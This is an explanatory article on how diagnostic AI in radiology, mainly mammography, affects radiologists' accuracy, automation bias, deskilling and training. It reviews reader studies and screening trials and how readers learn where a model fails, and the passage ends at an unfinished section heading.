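# How correcting diagnostic AI changes radiologists' skills, residents' training and the models themselves

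## What does a radiologist do when an AI reads the same image?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret images of the inside of the body to find and monitor disease. These images include X-rays, mammograms (X-rays of the breast), ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT), which combines many X-ray measurements into cross-sections of the body. Radiologists learn the work as residents, doctors in specialist training who read images under supervision for several years.

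Over the past decade, manufacturers have released a growing number of artificial intelligence (AI) products that analyse the images radiologists read and mark, score or describe what may be abnormal. In most uses, the radiologist still makes the diagnosis and is responsible for it. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for AI in medical imaging at Stanford University, told Knowable Magazine that radiologists have to evaluate each AI decision and pick out the rare ones that are wrong. This work may change radiologists' skills and what residents learn. It may also change the software, because manufacturers can train later versions on the corrections.

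### How many products there are

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale in the United States and keeps a public list called *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The consultancy IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026 in its guide to the list, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives about the same total. Radiology was the lead review panel for 135 (75%) of the 181 decisions dated 2026.

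That share has fallen slightly in recent years. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the 1,430 authorisations listed up to the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 15 of the 42 devices authorised before 2016, 85.5% of those authorised from 2020 to 2022, and 77.5% of those authorised from 2023 to 2025.

These figures overstate the number of products that offer a radiologist a second opinion. The radiology entries include whole MRI scanners and ultrasound machines, where the AI may only help to form the picture. A new version of an old product counts again if it needed its own authorisation. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common use was quantitative image analysis, such as measuring an organ or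 a lesion. The count also omits some AI devices, since the FDA finds them mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that the list is not comprehensive.

Authorisation does not mean that a device is used, as Lee and Youn point out, and it is weak evidence of benefit. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 devices cleared up to December 2025. The researchers could link only 1% of the radiology devices to a registered prospective trial, and across all specialties they found three devices that had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission. Clearance is even further from requiring evidence of how a device affects its users' skills.

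### How a reader reads, and where the skill comes from

Researchers who study how people perceive medical images commonly divide reading into search, recognition and decision, followed by a written report. For example, a chest X-ray may show a small nodule, a rounded spot in the lung that may be an early cancer. Sharp vision covers only a small area at a time, so the radiologist searches by moving their eyes over the image, and experienced readers routinely check places where bone or the heart can hide a lesion. The radiologist recognizes the nodule when they notice that one of the many rounded shadows is not part of a normal blood vessel or rib. They then decide whether the shadow matters, what it probably is and whether the patient needs a CT scan, and write a report for the doctor who requested the image.

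A reader can miss the nodule at any of these steps: by never looking at it, by looking without registering it, or by registering it and judging it harmless. Different AI products take over different steps. One that marks the image does some of the searching, one that gives a probability of cancer informs the decision, and one that drafts text does much of the reporting. If the reader loses practice, it is likely to be in the step that the software has taken over.

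Radiologists build the skill over thousands of cases, most of them normal, which teach them how much healthy people vary. Residents typically look at an image and commit to an interpretation before reviewing it with a supervisor, who may point out something they missed or remove a finding that isn't there. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) describes medical training in general as supervised work on progressively harder cases, with gradually increasing autonomy.

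Radiologists also learn from later results. A pathologist examines biopsy tissue for cancer, or a scan six months later shows that a nodule has grown. This feedback is slow and patchy. It comes mostly for patients whom somebody already suspected of disease, and a radiologist who called an image normal may never learn that it was not. An AI output is available as feedback for every case within minutes, but it is another interpretation of the image, with its own errors, and cannot replace a biopsy.

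### Where the AI comes in

Hospitals can use the same model at several points in this process. Some of the arrangements come from breast screening, where many programmes use double reading. Two readers interpret the same image, and the programme follows a set procedure to settle any disagreement, often by asking a third reader to decide.

| Arrangement | What the reader sees | What a correction consists of |
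|---|---|---|
| Output during reading | Marks, a score or a heat map, from the first look or on request | Dismissing a mark, or reporting something the model left unmarked |
| Output after reading | The same material, or an alert, once the reader has reached a view | Keeping the first view against the output |
| Worklist sorting (triage) | A flag, or a new order of cases, before the image opens | Reporting a flagged case as normal, or finding disease in an unflagged one |
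| AI in place of a second reader | Often nothing at first; the two results meet afterwards | A radiologist's ruling against the model's result |
| Draft report | Finished sentences | Deleting, adding or rewriting a finding |

A correction is any decision by a reader that departs from the model's output. A radiologist who glances at the model's mark, decides it is a vessel and moves on has corrected the model, but may leave no record of it. Changing a drafted report leaves two versions to compare, if the hospital keeps the first one.

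The AI outputs that radiologists see while reading an image differ in how much they help them check the model's result. A score of 80 on some scale indicates a degree of suspicion but gives no reason for it. A mark shows where to look. A heat map colours the regions that most influenced the model's result, so it looks like an explanation, but the colours can be misleading. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a review article, cites one study of chest X-rays in which some heat-map methods scored only 0.024 to 0.16, on a scale that runs to 1, at locating the disease. A radiologist who sees colour over healthy lung can't tell whether the model responded to the wrong thing or the heat map put the colour in the wrong place.

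Showing radiologists the AI's output only after they have read the image keeps it from influencing their first reading. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes this approach in breast screening, where the AI was used only after two human readers had agreed not to recall a woman for further tests. If the AI flagged her images, an arbitrator decided whether to recall her. In routine practice, over tens of thousands of examinations, this found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women screened, with few extra recalls. The two readers still did all their usual work, so they lost no practice.

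A triage model changes the order in which radiologists read cases. At one hospital service that used such a model for CT scans of the lung arteries, the average time to a report on scans showing a clot fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. A flag lets the reader know that something is probably there, even when it doesn't mark anything on the image. According to the same review, a trainee who opens a flagged case has lost the chance of a first look without a hint.

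A simulation by Ng and colleagues went further and used AI as the second reader on more than 280,000 mammography examinations. The AI's reading counted as the second whenever it agreed with the first radiologist's, and another radiologist read the examination only when they disagreed. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that this reduced second human readings by up to 87% while maintaining screening performance. Removing those readings also removes occasions for one radiologist to check another's work, which has consequences for teaching.

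Draft reports written by AI are the least settled arrangement. Experts have judged drafts from early systems clinically acceptable under constrained conditions. These systems use generative AI, models that produce new text or images, and in August the FDA (2026) was still asking for views on how to regulate medical devices that use it. The radiologist reads a complete interpretation first and has to notice both false statements and omissions. Omissions are presumably harder to notice because nothing in the draft indicates them.

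### Counting errors

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a radiologist or a model tells diseased cases from healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases called diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases called healthy. Suppose 1,000 women have a mammogram and 10 of them have cancer. A radiologist working alone finds 8 of the 10 cancers and clears 960 of the 990 healthy women, so her sensitivity is 80% and her specificity is about 97%. A model marks 9 of the 10 cancers and wrongly marks 99 healthy women, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

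Now she reads with the AI's marks on the screen. She accepts all 9 correct marks, including 2 on cancers she would have missed alone. She misses the tenth cancer, which she would have found alone, because the AI didn't mark it. She dismisses 79 of the 99 false marks and accepts the other 20, all on women she would otherwise have cleared. She still raises the same 30 false alarms of her own, all on images without a mark.

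The radiologist's sensitivity has risen from 80% to 90%, and her specificity has fallen to 95%. On the 100 images that the model got wrong, she corrected it 79 times and followed it 21 times, and she would have been right on her own in all 21 cases. Those 21 errors are examples of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. Some writers use the term only for accepting false alarms and call accepting a missed cancer automation complacency, but the wider usage covers both. Experimenters measure automation bias by deliberately showing readers wrong suggestions.

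In the example, the radiologist also makes 30 corrections that are wrong, because she raises false alarms where the model was right, so disagreeing with the model doesn't prove that a radiologist reads images well.

Averages can hide all of this, though they can also show a real gain. In a study of prostate MRI with 61 readers and 360 examinations, AI assistance raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. But an average over all cases mixes the many in which the model was right with the few in which it was wrong, and only the few test whether the reader can correct it. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggested a rough check to Knowable Magazine: somebody should talk to a radiologist who accepts 99 of every 100 results from a tool known to be 95% accurate. This catches only obvious overreliance, because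 a reader could reject exactly 5 results in 100 and pick the wrong 5.

### Three ways for skill to fail

Automation bias concerns what a reader does while the AI's output is on the screen. Separate, more recent terms describe changes in the reader's own ability. Natali and colleagues define deskilling as the decline of a clinician's existing skills through reduced practice, and distinguish it from "upskilling inhibition", the loss of opportunities to acquire skills. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on generative AI in medical training, use three categories, as other writers do: deskilling, again meaning decline through disuse; never-skilling, or failing to acquire a competence that should have formed during training; and mis-skilling, or acquiring a flawed competence that passes for real learning.

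An invented case shows how these differ. A man who smokes has a chest X-ray. A small cancer lies behind his left collarbone, and lower on the right his nipple casts a round shadow that looks like a nodule. The model marks the nipple shadow but not the cancer. A senior radiologist and a resident each read the image with the model's output visible, and both miss the cancer.

The senior radiologist learned to check behind the collarbones because bone hides things there. After some years of seeing the software's marks as soon as an image opens, she checks less often and less carefully. Her miss is deskilling if she would have found this cancer before and would now miss it even with the software off. The resident's miss is never-skilling, because he has always read with marks and never learned a search routine that includes the area behind the collarbones.

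He also reports the nipple shadow as a nodule. He has seen the model mark many such shadows, and on busy days no supervisor told him that the marks were wrong. He has become increasingly confident in mistaking these shadows for nodules, which is an example of mis-skilling. It may be the hardest of the three to notice, since his reports agree with the software.

At the time, nobody could tell these failures apart from automation bias or an ordinary miss. That would take unaided readings, with a different comparison for each failure. For deskilling, the senior radiologist's readings would be compared with their own earlier performance. For never-skilling, residents would be compared with others at the same stage who trained without the AI. For mis-skilling, one would check the unaided readings for the model's characteristic errors.

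The literature that Natali and colleagues reviewed largely lacked such comparisons. Their systematic search yielded 22 publications on AI and deskilling in medicine, three of them specifically about radiology. Six of the 22 were interview studies of what people believed or expected, and the rest were reviews, conceptual analyses, an essay and opinion pieces. Natali and colleagues call the evidence limited and do not treat decline as inevitable, since AI can also serve as a training tool and clinicians' work may shift towards supervising it. If the senior radiologist finds the cancer with the software's marks switched off, she has kept her skill, and the remedy is to change how and when the software shows her its output.

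## How often do radiologists catch the AI's mistakes?

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had the same readers interpret the same mammograms with the AI off and with it on, then looked separately at the cases the AI got wrong. The median reader found 39% of the cancers the AI had missed when it was on, compared with 71% when it was off. With the AI on, the median reader also cleared 39% of the healthy women it had wrongly marked.

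### Sixty mammograms, read twice

The ten readers worked for the UK National Health Service's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 cases unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI from Lunit that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers knew the right answer for each case from pathology or three years of follow-up, and they chose a set of cases on which the AI was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked regions in 14 healthy women. It was right on the other 32, marking 26 cancers and leaving 6 healthy women unmarked.

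Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 10 unaided but only 5 or 6 with the AI. The readers were experienced and had already shown they could see the disease on these images.

On mammograms with the missed cancers, the readers' eyes also paused slightly less often, 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's explanation that the readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so left lesions undetected. That may be part of the reason, but the difference seems too small to account for the loss of nearly half the cancers. Readings took a median of 25 seconds when the AI showed no marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, so the difference comes to less than one pause per reading. An average over the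 whole image could hide a bigger change at the cancer itself. Or the readers may have looked straight at the cancer, seen no mark on it and judged it harmless, in which case a longer search would not have helped.

Readers raised fewer false alarms when they could see the AI's marks, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. The median reader cleared 21% of the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked when reading unaided, and 39% with the marks on the screen. AuntMinnie describes one of these women, whose mammogram had three AI marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided, and two did so with the AI. Perhaps a score of 35 out of 100 reassured them about something they had already found suspicious. Hall concludes that radiologists' scepticism towards false marks is reasonably well calibrated, which is generous,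 since the median reader still raised a false alarm on 8 or 9 of the 14 women with the AI.

Another possible explanation is that the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, when they found fewer of the missed cancers and also raised fewer false alarms. All of them read unaided first, so familiarity with the task could have contributed. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes the same two changes in another test set with many cancers. With AI support, sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28% and readers took 38% less time. However, Taib's team saw changes in gaze only where the AI was wrong, and a general reluctance to recall should not depend on whether the AI was wrong. The healthy women without marks could have helped to test this explanation, but there were only six of them.

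Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to set their thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But lowering a model's threshold also adds marks, and readings with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds. The team also wants manufacturers to avoid adding marks, so they are in effect asking for a more accurate model.

### What a test set full of errors can show

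Forty of the 60 women had cancer, and the AI was wrong about 28 of the 60. Cancers and AI errors are both much rarer in screening. Figures that Sánchez (2026) gives for a large Swedish trial in *Augmentation or erosion?* imply 7 or 8 cancers per 1,000 women, including those that surfaced after a clear result. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers ran a model over past examinations that included 1,254 cancers, and it gave 79.9% of those cancers its top score of 10. If the same share held in Sweden, 10,000 examinations would contain about 15 cancers with a lower score. A lower score is not quite the same as a missing mark, so this is only a rough guide. Without enrichment, Taib's ten readers would each have needed to read about 10,000 mammograms to meet 14 such cancers.

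An enriched test set can show whether an effect exists and in which direction. Each reader served as their own comparison on the same images, so differences in skill between readers cannot explain the fall from 71% to 39%. The fall in a clinic could be larger or smaller than in the laboratory.

It could be too low because readers who see the AI fail on nearly half the cases have good reason to distrust it. Taib's readers also had little experience with AI. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser suggests that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in a system's performance once they are used to it performing well.

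The estimate could be too high because test readings don't affect patients, and because readers behave differently when they expect to find disease. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading unaided in the laboratory had markedly higher sensitivity and markedly lower specificity than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. A reader who finds 71% of the cancers in a test might find far fewer on an ordinary working day, so their detection rate would have less room to fall.

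### Why the average can still improve

A year earlier, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had also tracked readers' eyes in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, with results much more favourable to AI. Twelve breast radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, both unaided and with a product that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With AI, the area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This measure of accuracy is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy woman. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though neither change was statistically significant. Reading time hardly changed.

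With the AI, the radiologists looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds, against 4.4 without it) but looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, against 11.1%). These percentages are low because each gaze measurement counts only a small circle around the point of focus. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and it is when the AI has marked the right place. But a radiologist who searches this way could miss a cancer in the part of the breast they no longer look at.

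In RSNA's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers acknowledges that relying on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but considers the risk relatively low because AI can perform as well as radiologists. The Norwegian data make this less reassuring, because a model that performed about as well as a radiologist still missed almost a third of the cancers. When the researchers set the model's threshold to match the specificity of the first human reader, it found 68.3% of the cancers and the first reader found 68.6%.

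The Norwegian data also allow a rough calculation of how the average can improve while readers get worse at catching the model's errors. Of the 1,254 cancers, the programme's radiologists had found 949 at screening, without AI. The other 305 were interval cancers, which surfaced after a screening examination had given the all-clear. Suppose that the radiologists now read with the model's scores, and that two things change:

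- Among the cancers with a lower score, they lose the same proportion as Taib's readers did, whose detection fell from 71% to 39%. The 69 cancers that they used to find become 38.
- Among the cancers with the top score, they now find half of the 122 that they used to miss. This proportion is invented.

| | Top AI score | Lower AI score | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers in the sample | 1,002 | 252 | 1,254 |
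| Found by radiologists without AI | 880 | 69 | 949 (76%) |
| Found with AI, under these assumptions | 941 | 38 | 979 (78%) |

Overall sensitivity rises by about two percentage points, but sensitivity for the cancers with a lower score falls from 27% to 15%. The radiologists find more cancers overall as long as the AI leads them to more than 31 of the 122 cancers, about a quarter. A study that reported only the last column would correctly show a modest overall benefit, but it would not show that the radiologists no longer find the cancers of 31 women, who are different from the women who benefited.

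The calculation also shows how much Taib's result could matter. The Norwegian radiologists had also missed most of the cancers with a low AI score, so relying on the AI could not have delayed those women's diagnoses. It could only have delayed diagnosis of the 69 low-scoring cancers that the radiologists had detected, which were 5.5% of all the cancers.

An experiment with X-rays measured the same pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would improve average accuracy if it was right in more than about 26% of cases. Students gained nearly as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback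 (9.6 points), so the AI would have to be right in more than about 42% of cases to improve their average.

### What happened in real screening

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software, also marked suspicious regions on mammograms. US regulators approved it, and clinics adopted it widely and were paid to use it. Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the assumed benefit. Imaging Technology News (2023) mentions several studies in which CAD could impair radiologists' performance. A newer model may well be more accurate than CAD, but this history is a good reason to ask for results from clinics as well as laboratories.

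A week after Taib's paper, the same journal published a study by McCabe and colleagues of a workflow sold by DeepHealth, which employs McCabe. The study covered more than 577,000 mammograms, 95 radiologists and 109 sites in the United States, according to the company's own account, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026). The researchers compared results before and after the sites introduced the workflow. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that detection among the 60 general radiologists rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations. The 35 breast imaging specialists found 4.76 per 1,000 with the workflow, which was not a significant change from their earlier rate. The general radiologists also recalled more women, 10.4% instead of 9.06%, but a larger share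 of those recalled had cancer.

Pesapane presents McCabe's and Taib's studies as conflicting, and thinks the difference comes from who was reading alongside the AI. A simpler explanation is that Taib's team measured what readers did when the AI was wrong, while McCabe's team measured a total over all examinations, nearly all of which the AI presumably got right.

The American workflow also had a second safeguard. If the AI found an examination suspicious and the radiologist did not recall the woman, the software sent the images to a breast specialist for review. This catches cases where the radiologist wrongly overrules the AI, but not cancers that the AI missed, because those trigger no alert. Because of the extra review, the rise in detection cannot be credited to AI-assisted reading alone, and the researchers note that radiologists who knew about it may have recalled women differently.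 They had no data on interval cancers or false negatives, so they could not determine how many cancers both the AI and the radiologist overlooked.

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, has data on interval cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading without AI or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. Radiologists could also use the AI to help find lesions.

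In the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings (Sánchez). These figures alone don't rule out that radiologists found more of the cancers the AI marked and missed more of those it did not. Only one radiologist read each low-scoring scan, and that radiologist could see the low score. If these readers had missed many more cancers than usual, some of those cancers should have been found before the next screening round.

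In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The upper end is just within the 20% increase that the trial had set in advance as its limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

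This is the strongest evidence that a screening programme can use AI without missing more cancers overall. It does not show that, when the AI is wrong, readers are right as often as they would be without it. The rates are totals for each group, so extra cancers found with the AI's help could offset cancers missed through relying on it. The AI group also had one fewer radiologist for most examinations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the software.

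Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists the trial's main limits as its use of one make of mammography machine, one AI product and one round of screening. A single round provides little evidence of how radiologists read after years with the same software. The researchers also did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

### Does experience protect a reader?

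Before Taib's study, the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography was one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez reviews. The researchers wrote a suggested category for each of 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, and told 27 radiologists that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

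| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but they still followed or were misled by more than half of them. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. Taib's team improved on this by testing the same readers on the same cases without AI, and by using a real product and the errors it actually made.

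Experience protected readers more completely from the AI's mistakes in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14 of 30 with AI. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal both times.

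Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience but were not similarly protected against missing marks. A false mark directs the reader to a particular spot, where an expert can apply knowledge of harmless features that look like disease, but a missing mark gives them no spot to examine. Experience therefore plausibly helps more with false marks than with missing ones, but most of Taib's ten readers were too experienced for the study to test this.

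Experience is also a poor predictor of who benefits from AI overall. Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who looked for 15 abnormalities on chest X-rays. According to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026), some performed meaningfully worse with AI than without it, and years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not predict which ones. Experts may still be better at resisting bad advice. If they also gain less from good advice, because they more often know the answer already, their net benefit could be about the same as novices'.

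The bias may not be specific to advice from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### When the AI gives reasons

When AI marks a spot on a mammogram, it gives at most a score with the mark, while a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can offer a diagnosis and a paragraph supporting it. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study, published in August 2026, in which researchers at Seoul National University Hospital tested how this affects readers. Ten readers worked through 100 chest cases that included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET, a scan that shows metabolic activity. They first chose a diagnosis unaided, then read again with one of two randomly assigned models, according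 to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*.

GPT-5 was right 76% of the time, working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images. GPT-4o was right 27% of the time, but it had to interpret the images itself. Because the models received different material, the gap in accuracy is weak evidence of how the models themselves compare.

Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). Better arguments from the model made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). If both ratios refer to the same step in argument quality, a better argument raised the odds of accepting a correct suggestion by about 27% and the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%.

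In one case, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had a cough and breathlessness. Without the model, three of five readers chose the wrong diagnosis. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, and explained which signs on the CT scans pointed to it. All five readers then chose the right answer. In another case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma, with an argument that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted it.

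The study had only ten readers, and it used cases from a teaching collection, which were probably harder and more unusual than routine work. But the result gives some reason to doubt that explanations will let radiologists see when the AI is wrong. A reader needs to know a good deal about rare tumours to judge whether the AI's argument about one is sound.

The form of the AI's explanation also affects radiologists' accuracy. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which radiologists diagnosed most accurately when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to accept its mistakes when it gave a differential diagnosis, the list of possible explanations that doctors routinely write for one another.

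## What does correcting a model teach the person who corrects it?

A radiologist who reads with the same model for months will see it fail many times. She may notice that it often marks skin folds as masses, and then she can dismiss those marks quickly. If she also learned which cancers the model tends to miss, she would know when to search an unmarked image harder. She can learn this from experience if the errors are frequent and follow a pattern she can recognise, and if she soon finds out the right answer. Screening gives her plenty of practice with false marks but very little with missed cancers, and she often doesn't find out the right answer.

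### Learning where a model fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Users form their own picture of this boundary, which determines when they trust the model and can depend only on features they can see. When their picture is mistaken, they accept some of the model's wrong answers or override some of its right ones.

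To study how people learn where an AI fails, the researchers hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, so accepting paid off only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. A random rule determined which objects were defective, so workers could not learn to identify them on their own. They could earn a high score only by learning where Marvin failed, and they saw the result of each choice immediately.

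On average, the workers' choices moved closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those. She then made several mistakes on small blue circles before learning to override Marvin on those too, but later made a mistake on another red one. After about 45 rounds, she was overriding Marvin on small circles of any colour and made few further mistakes.

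Workers scored higher when Marvin's errors fitted a single description, such as "red and square", than when they fitted either of two descriptions. Scores were generally lower when the objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues also found that a boundary is easier to learn when the AI fails on every case that fits the description, not just some.

A mammogram is a harder case on all these counts. It has far more features than a coloured shape, and two images that look alike to a radiologist may differ in ways that affect the model, so the model's failures can seem random to her. She also has no compute button, so if she distrusts the model, she can rely only on her own reading. The game's results may overstate how well people learn, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, and some of the excluded workers may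 have been slow learners.

According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research has yet compared how different patterns of AI error affect users. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a model on subgroups of cases and tell users how it performs on each. This could spare users from having to discover some of the model's error patterns themselves, but only those the developers have found. What users have learned may also stop being true when the model is updated, a problem that *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines.

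### A year of screening mammograms

To estimate how many AI errors a screening radiologist could learn from in a year, suppose that she reads 5,000 mammograms, that 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer, and that the AI misses 10% of the cancers and flags 8% of the healthy women.

Of her 5,000 women, 30 have cancer and 4,970 do not. The AI marks 27 of the cancers and misses 3, and it also marks 398 healthy women. She sees about 133 false alarms for every missed cancer. That works out to between one and two false alarms every working day and one missed cancer every four months.

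The assumed cancer rate is a little below the Swedish trial's 7 or 8 per 1,000. The assumed miss rate is lower than that of the Norwegian model, which missed almost a third of the cancers at a threshold that matched a radiologist's specificity. A threshold that strict would also produce fewer false alarms, so the second column below assumes that the AI marks only 3% of healthy women.

| In one year of 5,000 mammograms | Assumed rates | Norwegian miss rate, with fewer false alarms |
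|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI misses | 3 | 9 or 10 |
| Healthy women the AI marks | 398 | 149 |
| False alarms per missed cancer | 133 | 16 |

Even in the second column, false alarms far outnumber missed cancers. Some of the Norwegian cancers may also have been invisible when the women had their mammograms, in which case radiologists could not have learned from them at the time.

So most of her chances to correct the AI involve dismissing a mark. She may become good at this, because she sees many examples and an AI's false marks probably have recognisable causes, such as skin folds or overlapping tissue. She would struggle to find a pattern in 3 missed cancers a year, especially if one is very small, one lies near the chest wall and one is hidden in dense tissue.

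### Which errors come to light

Radiologists get selective feedback. They find out whether some of their decisions were right but not others, and what they decide partly determines which ones they find out about.

| AI | Radiologist | What usually happens next | When an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks a region | Recalls the woman | More imaging, and perhaps a biopsy | Within weeks |
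| Leaves the image unmarked | Recalls the woman | More imaging, and perhaps a biopsy | Within weeks |
| Marks a region | Clears the woman | Another reader's opinion in some programmes, nothing in others | At once if the other reader recalls her, otherwise later or never |
| Leaves the image unmarked | Clears the woman | Nothing until the next screening | When symptoms appear or a later mammogram shows the cancer, if at all |

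The last row includes the errors that the radiologist and the AI share. Because they agreed, nobody has a reason to look at those images again. By the time the cancer appears, the woman may have gone to another hospital. For the radiologist to learn of the error, somebody has to find the old mammogram, check what the AI showed and tell her. Disagreements get more attention, but a second opinion can also be wrong. If a radiologist dismisses a mark and nobody objects, she can't tell that day whether she was right.

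Selective feedback can make an AI look better than it is. Suppose an AI correctly marks 27 of 30 cancers. A radiologist accepts all 27 marks and finds one of the 3 cancers that the AI missed, which is close to the 39% that Taib's median reader found. Of the 28 cancers she knows about, the AI missed one, so its miss rate appears to be about 4% when it is really 10%. If she had relied on the AI more heavily and found none of the 3, it would appear to have missed nothing, and she would have even less evidence against relying on it.

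Disagreements also teach little if nobody examines them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital that used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age (a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is). The AI results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists more uncertain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the results in their final judgements, which they did by questioning each result and relating the tool's claim to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments did not question the results in this way or use them in their decisions.

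A radiologist who ignores an AI is protected from its errors but learns little about where it fails. Questioning the AI takes time, which a radiologist with a long worklist may not have. We can't tell from the fieldwork, which describes how radiologists worked, whether those who questioned the AI became better at spotting its mistakes.

### When people learn the errors themselves

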